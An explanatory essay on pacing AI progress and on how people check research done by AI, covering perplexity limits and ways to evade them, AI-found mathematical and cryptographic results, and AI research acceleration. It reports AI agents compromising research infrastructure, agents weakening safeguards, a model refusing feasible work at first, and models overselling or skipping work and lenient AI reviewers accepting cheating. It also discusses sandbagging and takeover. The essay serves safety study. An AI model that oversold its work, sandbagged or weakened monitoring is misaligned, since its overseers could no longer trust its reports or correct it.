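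OpenAI's models have become much more capable with little change in perplexity. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their perplexity was roughly the same, but they scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in perplexity, despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

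In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this effect in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Models with the same perplexity still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. This suggests that a perplexity limit would only halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of about a third to three-quarters of the original speed. In the illustrative model, halving the speed would double the starting case from 5,000 researcher-years to about 10,000. That would be well worth having, but Ivanov's result may not carry over to the leading companies' models, and companies would probably work harder on other kinds of training once they couldn't improve pretraining.

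The incentive to rely on reinforcement learning matters even more if capability and goals are only loosely connected. Christiano and Byrnes both think training that rewards results is more likely to produce dangerous goals than training that imitates people. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore slow the growth of capability but make each gain bring more goal-directedness. The useful range would last more years but might end at a lower level of capability.

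*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could evade the limit by building an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model's perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, still think the proposal would be better than nothing.

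Larsen and colleagues are more worried about progress that companies discover but do not use. If a company spent a year at the limit while still improving its training methods, it could apply a year's worth of improvements as soon as the limit rose. Anyone who stole those improvements could use them immediately. The resulting jump might take AI across the whole useful range. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict research on better pretraining methods too. They also think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

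Any limit also has to be set at the right level. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Without such predictions, developers can't use perplexity alone to stop just before AI becomes able to take control. They can instead increase capabilities in small steps and test thoroughly after each one. If the useful range were 8 points wide on the Epoch index, steps of 2 points would give them at least three chances to stop inside it, while a single step of 10 points could take them past it.

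Small steps help only if companies stop when the tests go badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or legally required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He also proposes principles for legislation. Until such laws exist, a company that finds a worrying result will have to decide whether holding back the model is worth falling behind its competitors.

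## How much useful work AI has done, and what can be checked

People can use research done by AI only if they can tell whether it is right or have good reason to trust the system that did it. In 2026, AI did enough research to show how much the difficulty of checking it depends on the subject. Some results took hours to check, and others took a month.

People kept control while AI did this work, but there was at least one security incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI had not lost control, because it could still switch the systems off. But the pause reduced the amount of useful work done,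 and worse incidents would presumably reduce it more.

### A proof that a computer can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. In the solution, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest produces a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster, while its energy stays finite.

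The work began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other Millennium problems and showed them that solution. It also shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

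The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), or very roughly 100 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to read them. Nobody had to, because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean would reject a faulty step whether the agents had included it by mistake or to mislead people. According to Quanta Magazine, the check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

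*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that writing such proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently, so AI has made some mathematics easier to check as well as to produce. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share is about $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less to run.

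A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one people care about. That was fairly easy here, because the problem had an official wording. It would be much harder for a theorem about whether an AI is "honest" or "under control", since people disagree about how to define those terms.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

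A later release shows that errors can get through without a complete check. On 6 October, OpenAI published a larger set of mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 that day.

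### Two attacks on cryptography

Two results in cryptography make a good comparison because the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, produced both at a cost of about $100,000 each, but only one was easy to check.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. HAWK is designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attack would be possible if a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could be found efficiently, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's grid.

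Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, directed several copies of Claude in a search for an attack on HAWK. One copy wrongly rejected the crucial idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. For a small version of HAWK, it reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK over its rivals.

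Sceptics can check this result without understanding the mathematics. The code recovers a key for a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, and anyone can then test whether the key signs messages correctly.

The second attack concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often test weaker versions with fewer. Mythos made the best existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can test the attack by running it, and someone has to check the argument instead.

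| Result | Time for AI to find it | How people checked it | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | A computer checked the proof | 17 hours, including translation by AI |
| HAWK | Under 60 hours | They ran the attack | A few hours |
| Seven-round AES | A week | Two researchers studied it | Nearly a month |

The two researchers were not cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker. Even so, if ten AI systems each found one such result a week, checking them at this rate would take about 80 people working full time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, concludes that verifiability is now the bottleneck. The cryptographer has used advanced models for research and finds them good at producing real results, but much better at producing misleading ones that look real.

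### How much AI contributes to AI research

AI research is usually easier to check than the AES attack, because developers can train a model and measure whether it improves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks assigned by staff without human intervention. Task length is the estimated time a person would need.

| Task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
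|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If half of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 35%. If researchers learn to delegate easier tasks, so that 80% are easy, the rate rises to 50% with no change in the agents. The company would still benefit, but the higher rate wouldn't be evidence that the agents had become more capable.

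The time saved at a 46% success rate depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 three-hour tasks and the agents complete 46, which saves 138 hours before any checking. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing all 100 results takes 50 hours and the net saving is 88 hours. If each review takes an hour and a half, reviewing takes 150 hours, and doing everything by hand would have been quicker.

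OpenAI's staff evidently think agents are worth having. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at public prices. In a survey, the median respondent said a team should give up 40% of its staff rather than lose the best agents for three months. But The Rundown AI reports that staff OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

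Anthropic's figures show a similar trend to OpenAI's. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude, which is a weakness because models may overstate their own work.

METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI's help was speeding Anthropic up. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

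Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration is clearest on tasks with definite answers. If AI speeds up these tasks most, it will help developers raise benchmark scores before it helps anyone work out whether a more capable system is safe.

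### Experiments and arguments in safety research

Carlsmith's hopes for automated alignment research depend on this difference. In the essay that proposed using AI to test ways of evaluating research, Carlsmith compares three kinds of work:

- **Raising a score.** Anyone can see whether a model does better on a benchmark.
- **Ordinary experimental science.** Researchers can repeat an experiment, change its conditions and see whether its predictions hold.
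- **Conceptual research.** People mostly have to think about an argument and decide whether it convinces them.

Suppose an AI reports that a new training method halves reward hacking. Another team can train models with and without the method and count how often each one cheats. This would show whether the result is real, though it might not apply to later models. Now suppose the AI argues that a superintelligence trained in this way would never want to take control. No experiment on today's models can settle that, and experts already disagree about which human work on such questions is any good. Similarly, critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly accepted its measurements but disputed what they implied about much more capable systems.

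Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental work first, along with work that formal proofs can check. AI could then run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise other AI systems, how training generalises and how to detect deception. People would use the results to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual research. This is a good plan if methods that catch errors in experiments also catch errors in arguments, but nobody can yet be sure that they do.

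People usually judge research by who did it as well as what it says. A scientist who can't follow every step of a colleague's paper may still have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith notes that such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so people have to rely more on examining the work itself. There are also few examples of excellent alignment research to train on, and few experts to grade new attempts.

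He doesn't think a lack of ability will be the obstacle for long. An AI that took control would probably eventually need to solve the alignment problem for itself, so he expects any system capable of taking control to be capable of first-rate alignment research too. There would then probably be a period when AI could do this research but not yet take control, and the difficulty would be getting it to do its best.

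### If a model withholds effort

An AI could deliberately hinder safety research by inserting errors or by doing worse work than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging may be harder to notice because every result the AI delivers could be correct.

When people can recognise good work, they can discourage a model from holding back by rewarding its best attempts in training. They can also compare models, or give the task to many copies, and see whether any does better. But in conceptual research, they may not know what full effort would look like. If a model produces competent but unoriginal essays about alignment for a year, people can't easily tell whether it is hiding better ideas or has none.

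A version of this problem arose in the AES work, though there is no sign that Claude was holding back deliberately. At first Claude refused to try, insisting that nobody could improve on existing attacks. Anthropic's researcher told it that models tend not to try because they assume such problems are impossible. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and after more encouragement it found one. If the researcher had believed its first answer, they would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability.

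### Work that looks better than it is

A model can also produce misleading work without aiming to sabotage anything. In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, described "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to look as if it has done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. The author based this account mainly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects with little supervision.

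In one of these, a small research project, the author asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and test some further ideas. The reversal curse is the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so, and these tended to be the harder parts, especially those a program could not easily check. Its report might list the completed work at length, with check marks, and mention what was missing only in passing, if at all. When the author asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

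A second copy of the model was a useful reviewer in simple cases but was often too easily persuaded. Some reviewers accepted work that involved cheating, occasionally when they had been instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. When a model appointed its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. Attempts that involved cheating could also look better to reviewers than honest ones, although they achieved less.

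Redwood Research doesn't think the models had a coherent hidden goal. The author suspects they had a jumble of habits that scored well in training, because the people or programs grading difficult tasks could not always tell finished work from work that only looked finished. The evidence is one person's experience, and the way the author used the models probably made the problem more common. The models are also several versions old. The author gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, but thought something similar was very likely to persist in work that is very hard to check.

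### Less useful work from the same ability

Suppose an AI produces 100 research reports, of which 40 are sound, and people have time to examine 50. If the AI honestly flags 50 of the 60 bad reports, people can examine the other 50 and find all 40 sound ones. If it presents every report as a success and people pick 50 at random, they will find about 20 sound ones. The research is equally good in both cases, but people get about half as much use out of it in the second.

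Producing more reports doesn't solve this. If people choose the most impressive of many attempts, and attempts that cheat look more impressive, having more attempts to choose from can make their choice worse. Averaging wouldn't help either, because it removes random errors, and these errors all tend to make the work look better than it is. In the rough model of how much work people could get from AI before it could take control, both problems reduce the share of the work people can trust.

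Redwood Research adds that people would need a more capable model, which is more dangerous, to get the same amount of useful work. The useful range would therefore start at a higher level of capability. If the level at which AI could take control stayed the same, the range would be narrower, even though no AI had tried to gain power.

Overselling would probably harm safety research more than capabilities research. Companies have strong reasons to fix overselling where it is easy to see. A company that wants a higher benchmark score will soon notice if an agent's improvement isn't real, and customers will complain about software that doesn't work. But flaws in an argument that a future system will be safe may go unnoticed for years. In April 2026 the author thought the difference was still modest but expected it to grow as companies solved the problems that hurt them most.

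More effort on safety would not necessarily make up for this. EconoTimes reports that the weeks of work OpenAI counted as contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributes the increase to new staff, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The tally does not measure how much the researchers learned. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

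### When people could hand over decisions

If AI gets much faster at research than people are at checking it, people may have to choose between slowing down and accepting unchecked work. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. An AI can match the best human researchers well before then. People could let it work continuously, examine its results as they arrived and intervene only when they found a problem.

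Redwood Research expects that, by default, people will need to hand nearly all safety work to AI quickly once AI reaches a certain level of capability. For the handover to go well, the AI would have to be very good at open-ended, confusing tasks that are hard to check, which are the tasks Redwood found current models do worst. Improvements that companies make for their customers would also have to carry over to safety research, where people notice mistakes more slowly. Redwood doubts that commercial incentives will be enough.

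It would also help to know whether a model reports its own failures. Researchers could set long tasks where they can tell exactly which steps the model skipped, and count how often it tells them without being asked. A model that completed half of its tasks and reliably identified its failures would be safer to depend on than one that completed 70% but claimed to have completed them all.

Good results on such a test would not be enough on their own. Redwood Research warns that training can reward cheating, while companies choose training methods by how well their models behave in use. These pressures favour models that cheat in training and behave well everywhere else. Some models might do this for harmless reasons, but a model hiding a long-term aim would behave the same way.
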